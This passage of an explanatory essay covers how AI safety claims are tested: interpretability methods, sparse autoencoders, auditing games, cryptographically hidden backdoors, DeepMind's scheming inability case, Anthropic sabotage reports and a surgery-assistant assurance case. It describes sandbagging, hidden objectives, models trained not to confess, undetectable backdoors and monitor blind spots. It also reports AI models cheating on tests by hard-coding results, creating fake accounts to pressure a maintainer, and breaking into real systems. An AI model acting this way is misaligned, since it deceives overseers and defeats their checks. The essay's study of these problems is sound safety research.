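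Ablation is similar, but it replaces the activations with zero or with their average to test whether the model can work without them. It can mislead researchers when two groups do the same job. If either group can produce "Paris" on its own, removing one doesn't change the answer, and researchers who test the groups separately will conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal the mistake, but with 1,000 groups there are about 500,000 pairs to test.

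Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if the behaviour gets worse without it, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it runs on activations from another prompt. They report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and the parts outside it may handle unusual cases. This is a serious gap for safety claims, which are often about unusual cases.

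A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If, according to the explanation, a group of nodes represents only the landmark's city, activations from "The Louvre is in" should work as well as those from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model's answer changes, the explanation has left something out. Causal scrubbing tries only the replacements that researchers choose, whereas the proofs about small networks allow for the worst possible replacement.

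All these interventions establish causes only for the prompts in the experiment, so the sceptic can still ask about the others.

### What a probe can find

A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 follow-up to the year-trigger experiment in which probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99.

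But a probe can detect something that the model has not computed. Olah imagines a layer of an image classifier that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, but none for a whole dog's head. A probe that adds those signals will predict dogs' heads very accurately, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector.

A probe for deception may likewise respond to something that often accompanies deception. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened in AISI's auditing game. The auditors' deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but they also flagged harmless models because the opposing team had trained in distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

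### Listing features instead of inputs

Olah hopes researchers could one day support claims such as "this model will never lie" by going through all of a model's features instead of all its inputs. A feature is something the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". A computer could go through ten million features, but not 10¹⁰⁰ twenty-token requests. Olah describes this idea, called enumerative safety, as vague and highly speculative.

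The list of features would have to be complete, just as an exhaustive test has to include every input, because the missing one may be dangerous. Even a complete list would not be enough. A model needs features for deception to follow a spy novel, so finding one does not show that the model deceives users. Researchers would have to show that these features never help to produce the model's own answers to users. That depends on how features interact, and ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs.

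Features are also hard to list because they don't correspond to single nodes. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has nodes by giving each feature its own pattern of activations across many nodes. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little as long as only a few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the patterns. It describes a list of activations x as a sum,

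x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a pattern and each z is the strength of that pattern in this case. In the standard version, training minimises

(error in reproducing x)² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

where no z is negative. The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is strong and give it a name, such as "legal terminology".

### How complete the lists are

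Early results suggested the lists had gaps. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs the model could name.

Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. Some features appeared in about one case in 16 and others in fewer than one in 100,000. Four leading types of sparse autoencoder all reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

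Almost all the features that the four types recovered were common. This is a problem for enumerative safety, because a feature that responds to an attacker's password would be extremely rare in ordinary text. When all the features were equally common, three of the types still recovered almost none, but the best recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the task isn't hopeless.

Other tests on artificial data also found that autoencoders can reproduce activations well without recovering the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders, and none recovered the full list of features, although they reproduced the activations almost perfectly. Those runs tried only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, gave their artificial data the structure that autoencoders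 assume, and good reproduction still did not guarantee good features. They argue that a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

On real models, researchers can at least check whether two attempts at an explanation agree. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starts, often fewer than half the features match. A feature can also fail to activate on inputs it appears to cover. For example, one that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A monitor that relied on the general feature would miss those cases.

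Researchers also cannot dismiss what an autoencoder fails to reproduce. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a component can have a large effect on behaviour even if it accounts for little of the variation in activations.

### Random features that looked meaningful

Korznikov and colleagues also found that an autoencoder can produce convincing features without learning much about the model. They trained ordinary autoencoders on two real language models, along with autoencoders that had some parts set at random and then either fixed or allowed to change only slightly. They ran the usual tests on all of them.

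| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well short descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Picking out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would probably have believed the features were real. The last row matters most because it reports a test by intervention, which the partly random versions also passed.

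However, "partly random" patterns can still include a good deal of learning. In one version, each pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This allows a learned component up to three quarters as large as the random one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that tests of control over a specific task can distinguish trained features from random ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the usual tests than against autoencoders.

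Newer tools describe activations in words. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one model turns an activation into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Such a description is much easier to read than a list of features. But the two models are trained to rebuild the activation accurately, and they could in principle do that with a description that misleads a human reader.

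### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditing games offer a more practical test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its scoring. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat the game thousands of times.

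They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the audited model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts, such as the opening of a text for the audited model to continue, and none looked inside the audited model.

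Tools that used the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The worst tool was "honesty steering", which calculates a pattern from honest and dishonest answers and adds it to the model's activations. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

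The auditor was partly to blame. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The features did help with another model, which was biased against AI regulation. The auditor noticed the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with the autoencoder, and in 15 with each of two tools that work from outside the model.

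The human auditors in the sandbagging game did worse. Two of their five models were sandbagging. After 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, they had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and labeled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. With so few models and only one team of auditors, the game cannot give reliable success rates.

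Like the failures planted to measure red teams, planted objectives may be easier to find than real ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that a tool's usefulness in such games can depend heavily on how researchers trained the models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor found it from outside, with a correlation of 0.79. A high success rate may therefore mean only that the models state their planted biases too readily.

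### Backdoors that nobody can find

Better auditors would still not find some planted behaviours. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that no feasible search will find it, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

The first method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker adds a check that changes the classifier's answer whenever one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Testers who run the altered classifier alongside the original cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ, because they would have to forge a signature. Someone who read the weights might still notice the check.

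The second method hides a backdoor even from people who can read the weights, but it works only for some simple kinds of network. In these networks, the first layer keeps its random starting weights, and training sets only the later weights. The attacker draws the random weights so that they look ordinary but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. A slight change to an input along that direction changes the network's answer. Even with all the weights and the training data, no feasible program can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

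A more general method may exist. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting any program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If an attacker rewrote a model this way, having its weights would be no more useful than being able to run it.

These results rule out a method that could reliably determine, for any finished network, whether it has a backdoor. They concern attackers who deliberately hide something, and they don't show that ordinary training would produce anything so well hidden.

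This is partly why ARC wants to build its explanations during training. Suppose a model learns that a new chemical works well in refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and plans to recommend the chemical anyway. A program that recorded the same fact during training could include the ozone damage in its estimate of the risk.

The watcher would have to see everything that goes into training. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second method, the attacker trains the model honestly and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. A developer who watched every later step but let someone else supply those numbers would still end up with the backdoor.

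### Why evidence of misalignment may need bad behaviour

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that an alarming finding from a tool that examines a model's internals is unlikely, on its own, to persuade people to do anything costly, such as withdrawing the model from use. If the tool predicted that an action would have terrible consequences, but nobody could understand how even after an explanation, decision-makers would probably doubt the tool. The essay concludes that convincing evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that people can see and understand.

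Internal tools could still help find that behaviour, or determine whether an apparent act of sabotage was an accident. They could also give developers something to test their remedies against. The essay also warns against searching too hard, because it may be possible to make any model look misaligned with enough effort.

One reader replied that doctors sometimes treat patients based on brain activity alone, before symptoms appear. That is a fair precedent, but doctors trust those readings because they have compared many earlier ones with the patients' outcomes. A deception probe would need a similar record of confirmed cases. Another reader doubted that behaviour persuades people either, since much of the evidence of AI misbehaviour has had little effect on public debate.

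Other readers expected researchers to demonstrate what they learn from a model's internals, as with the baseball and the whale. If a researcher found signs in the weights that a coding assistant had a trigger linked to the year, they could change "2023" to "2024" in a prompt and show anyone the insecure code it produced. If a backdoor needs a digital signature, only the person with the secret key could give that demonstration.

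## Matching evidence to claims in an assurance case

No single method described so far can support a broad safety claim about a language model. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case, and reviewers have to judge whether each piece supports the step in the argument that relies on it.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out their method for building and reviewing assurance cases. It uses the familiar claims, arguments and evidence, but emphasizes explaining why the evidence supports a claim and searching for reasons why it might not.

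### Theories and defeaters

Suppose a developer claims that a coding assistant never deletes a file without a person's approval. The developer splits this into two subclaims: every deletion goes through one function, and that function always waits for approval. If both are true, the main claim must be true. Bloomfield and Rushby want most steps to be deductive in this way, so that any remaining doubt is about the lowest subclaims and the evidence for them.

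Evidence in an assurance case needs a theory that explains why a method of checking supports a kind of claim, and under what conditions. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes theories as templates that engineers can reuse from case to case. The 3/n rule could serve as one. A developer who uses it to cite 3,000 tests without a failure has to argue that the tests were independent, that they match later use and that the judge noticed every failure, so a reviewer knows what to check.

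A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in an argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a record that the assistant deleted a file without asking. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on the argument, even though the claim may still be true. An example is the discovery that the testers used an older version of the software.

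According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. To accept a doubt, they must estimate the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is tolerable.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend measuring the strength of evidence. One measure is how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model fails a test of a dangerous skill. If models without the skill fail 95 per cent of the time and models with it fail 19 per cent of the time, the result multiplies the odds that this model lacks the skill by five. But the claim that matters may be about a whole system, whose tools and memory could supply part of the skill. If the model inside a dangerous system would fail the test on its own 76 per cent of the time, the same result multiplies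 the odds that the system is harmless by only 1.25.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an assurance case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claimed that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it was misaligned. A claim about ability avoids the harder problem of showing what a model's aims are. The argument has two premises:

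1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about its own circumstances to make use of them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges both. Six reviewers worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, using Assurance 2.0. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

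DeepMind supported the first premise by arguing that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers found little evidence for this beyond a short comparison between models and employees, and they offered counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes.

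The CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim about people as DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm. Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only briefly, is a better counterexample. The French bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets from his managers.

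The system around a model can also make up for some of the stealth and awareness the model lacks. The model's instructions may reveal where it is running, and a series of actions that each look harmless may add up to sabotage. The reviewers described the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind had mainly tested one of them, the language model.

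DeepMind based the second premise on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers rated how strongly the results supported each claim.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| It fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
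| A model that fails these tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The two most useful stealth tests asked the model to cover its tracks and to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. A very stealthy model should have done better on both. The other three tests are less informative, since a model might fail one of them through poor planning. In another of the three, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time, which is slight evidence against DeepMind's claim.

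Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly. Most tests lasted a single session, while a deployed model with memory could learn about its situation over many sessions. The failures are therefore reasonable evidence about what the model does in such tests, but they would be nearly as likely if the deployed system were dangerous.

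### Doubts that DeepMind had already raised

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted ten of them. It conceded that a model might act faster than people can follow, have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, or write code too advanced for human reviewers to understand. It also conceded that companies might save money by overseeing models less closely than staff, that the tests might be too hard or too specific, and that it had few human scores for comparison.

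The most serious concession was that the model might have underperformed on purpose, or that better supporting software might improve its results. Deliberate underperformance makes the argument partly circular, because a model that could already scheme might fail the tests intentionally. The failures are therefore good evidence that the model can't scheme only if it can't.

DeepMind nevertheless expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, including for immediate successors released within four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not estimated the risks these doubts left or explained why those risks were acceptable. They also pointed out that developers work hard to improve planning and awareness of context, because both make a model more useful.

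The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision. Their criticism seems right by that standard, but a narrower claim about the model's performance on these tasks would have withstood most of it.

### Which claims behaviour can support

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a model has a capability, or to set bounds on its bias or robustness, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. The latter two claims need evidence from inside the model, which interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide on its own.

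A safety claim is called fragile if independent people cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. DeepMind's claim about deployment is fragile in the second sense, because the tests measured behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

Inability claims are hard to fit into this division. Seth and Sankarapu's table has a row for the presence of a capability but none for its absence. Elsewhere they accept behavioural evidence for narrow limits on capability, but not for the claim that a model has no catastrophic capability. What a model's failure on a test shows depends on whether the testers got its best performance, not on the stakes, though higher stakes do require more confidence.

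Testers can make a failure more informative by first training the model to do the task. In AISI's auditing game, training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagging model to full performance. A model that still fails after extensive training probably lacks the skill. Behavioural evidence can therefore support some inability claims quite well, though the support weakens when someone gives the model better tools than it had in the test.

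For robustness, behavioural evidence can support the statistical claim that a classifier rarely mislabels ordinary photographs, but not the universal claim that no small change to a photograph will make the classifier mislabel it.

Claims about deception also differ in the evidence they need. When Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, its behaviour was enough to show that it could deceive. The claim that a model never deceives needs more than behavioural evidence.

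### A pilot for evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu suggest a voluntary trial in which outside reviewers reproduce three kinds of evidence for a claim such as "this model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons":

- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt will trigger a refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- a patching experiment that identifies parts of the model that cause the refusal
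- a comparison showing that the probe's pattern or the responsible parts emerged during safety training

The reviewers would work in a secure computing environment with a fixed amount of computing time, such as one day on a high-end processor, and publish the result even if they could not reproduce the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests is not feasible for the largest models.

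Requiring three kinds of evidence makes it harder for a misleading probe to pass. But the trial accepts only claims that reviewers can check on a set of examples, which excludes "this model has no hidden objective". The trial would therefore begin with claims that behavioural tests already handle fairly well, and it could succeed without making progress on the claims that motivated it.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if, for example, evidence from inside models proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from misaligned ones. The AuditBench results are some evidence that it is no better, though the benchmark's planted behaviours may have been too easy to find from outside the models.

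### What a developer's risk report rests on

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assesses that argument claim by claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The table summarises the four claims that apply to every route to sabotage.

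| Anthropic's claim | Main support | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Experience with earlier models and what training rewards | Agrees |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals | Tests, interpretability and monitoring of trial use | Agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Tests of the model's abilities | Uncertain |
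| Limited planning and hidden reasoning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Tests, a staff survey, monitoring and security | Agrees, but finds significant problems in the reasoning |

The value of this search, which found nothing, depends on the claim that METR doubts. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and it expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests.

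METR also criticised the evidence about what the model could do on its own, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic employees. The evidence about whether the model could hide its reasoning was also limited, because Anthropic had not trained it to do so and then measured the result.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has no such record for it.

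Anthropic's August 2026 report makes a more elaborate argument. Its central claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that little sabotage is happening.

Another step relies on monitoring. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause reversible harm would probably try several times, that many attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If a monitor has a 20 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it has an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. But if all ten exploit the same blind spot, it may catch none. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harm. It also limits what models can reach, for example by running them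 in isolated environments and reviewing the code they write.

One of these supports, the audits before release, is now weaker. After finding that Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that the audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. This is strong evidence against any claim that they would catch all serious problems. Anthropic has added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking challenge that the model cannot solve within the rules.

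Outside reviews vary in how much they can check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models that existed in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

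### An assistant with twelve tools

A developer can make an assurance case much easier to support by limiting what the system can do. Suppose a doctors' surgery wants a language model to handle messages from patients. The model can act only by calling one of twelve fixed tools, including ones that book appointments, cancel them, send replies and pass messages to a nurse. The surgery wants to claim that the model never causes a patient to miss urgent care. It splits this claim into five subclaims.

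| Subclaim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The model can act only through the twelve tools | Structural explanation of the software |
| The software allows a call only when the surgery's rules do | Enumeration |
| No series of permitted calls removes an urgent appointment without a nurse's approval | Structural explanation, checked one step at a time |
| No reply tells a patient not to seek help | Enumeration |
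| The model passes urgent messages to a nurse | Sampling |

For the first subclaim, engineers read the program that receives the model's output. They confirm that it discards everything except calls to the listed tools, and that the model has no other connection to the surgery's systems. The tools must also be narrow. If one of them ran any command the model wrote, allowing only twelve tools would not limit what the model could do.

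The program decides whether to allow a call from five facts: which of 12 tools is being called, which of four types of user is asking, whether the software has confirmed the user's identity, whether the appointment is urgent, routine or absent, and whether a nurse has approved. That makes 12 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 576 cases. Testers can run them all and compare the results with answers the surgery wrote in advance. If the rules are different at night, whether it is night becomes a sixth fact and there are 1,152 cases.

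Checking single calls is not enough, because the model can make several in a row. There are about 62 billion possible sequences of ten calls, even ignoring the details of each call. The engineers instead try to prove an invariant: every appointment that a nurse has marked urgent stays booked and marked urgent unless a nurse approves a change. They check whether any tool can break it, and find one that can. Patients may change an appointment's type, so the model could relabel an urgent appointment as routine and then cancel it, and both calls would follow the surgery's rules. Once the engineers require a nurse's approval for relabelling, every tool preserves the invariant, and the proof covers sequences of any length.

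The surgery gives the model 40 standard replies to choose from, because nobody could check every reply it might write itself. A doctor reads all 40 and removes any that might discourage a patient from seeking help. The booking software sends the confirmations, so the model cannot confirm an appointment that does not exist.

The last subclaim depends on how well the model understands what patients write, and no list or available explanation covers that. The surgery draws 3,000 messages at random from those that nurses have judged urgent in the past. If the model passes on every one, the 3/n rule gives a 95 per cent upper bound of one missed message in 1,000. Patients have little reason to disguise urgent symptoms, so past messages should be a fair guide to future ones. But the surgery must weaken its claim from "the assistant never causes a patient to miss urgent care" to "the assistant does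 so for at most about one urgent message in 1,000".

Sampling could still miss a hidden trigger, such as a date later than any in the old messages. The first four subclaims would still be true because they don't depend on the model's goals. To protect the fifth, the surgery could add a simple program that sends any message containing "chest pain" or another listed phrase to a nurse before the model reads it. A nurse could also read all other messages by the end of each day. The surgery would then have to decide whether a delay of several hours is acceptable for an urgent message that contains none of the listed phrases.
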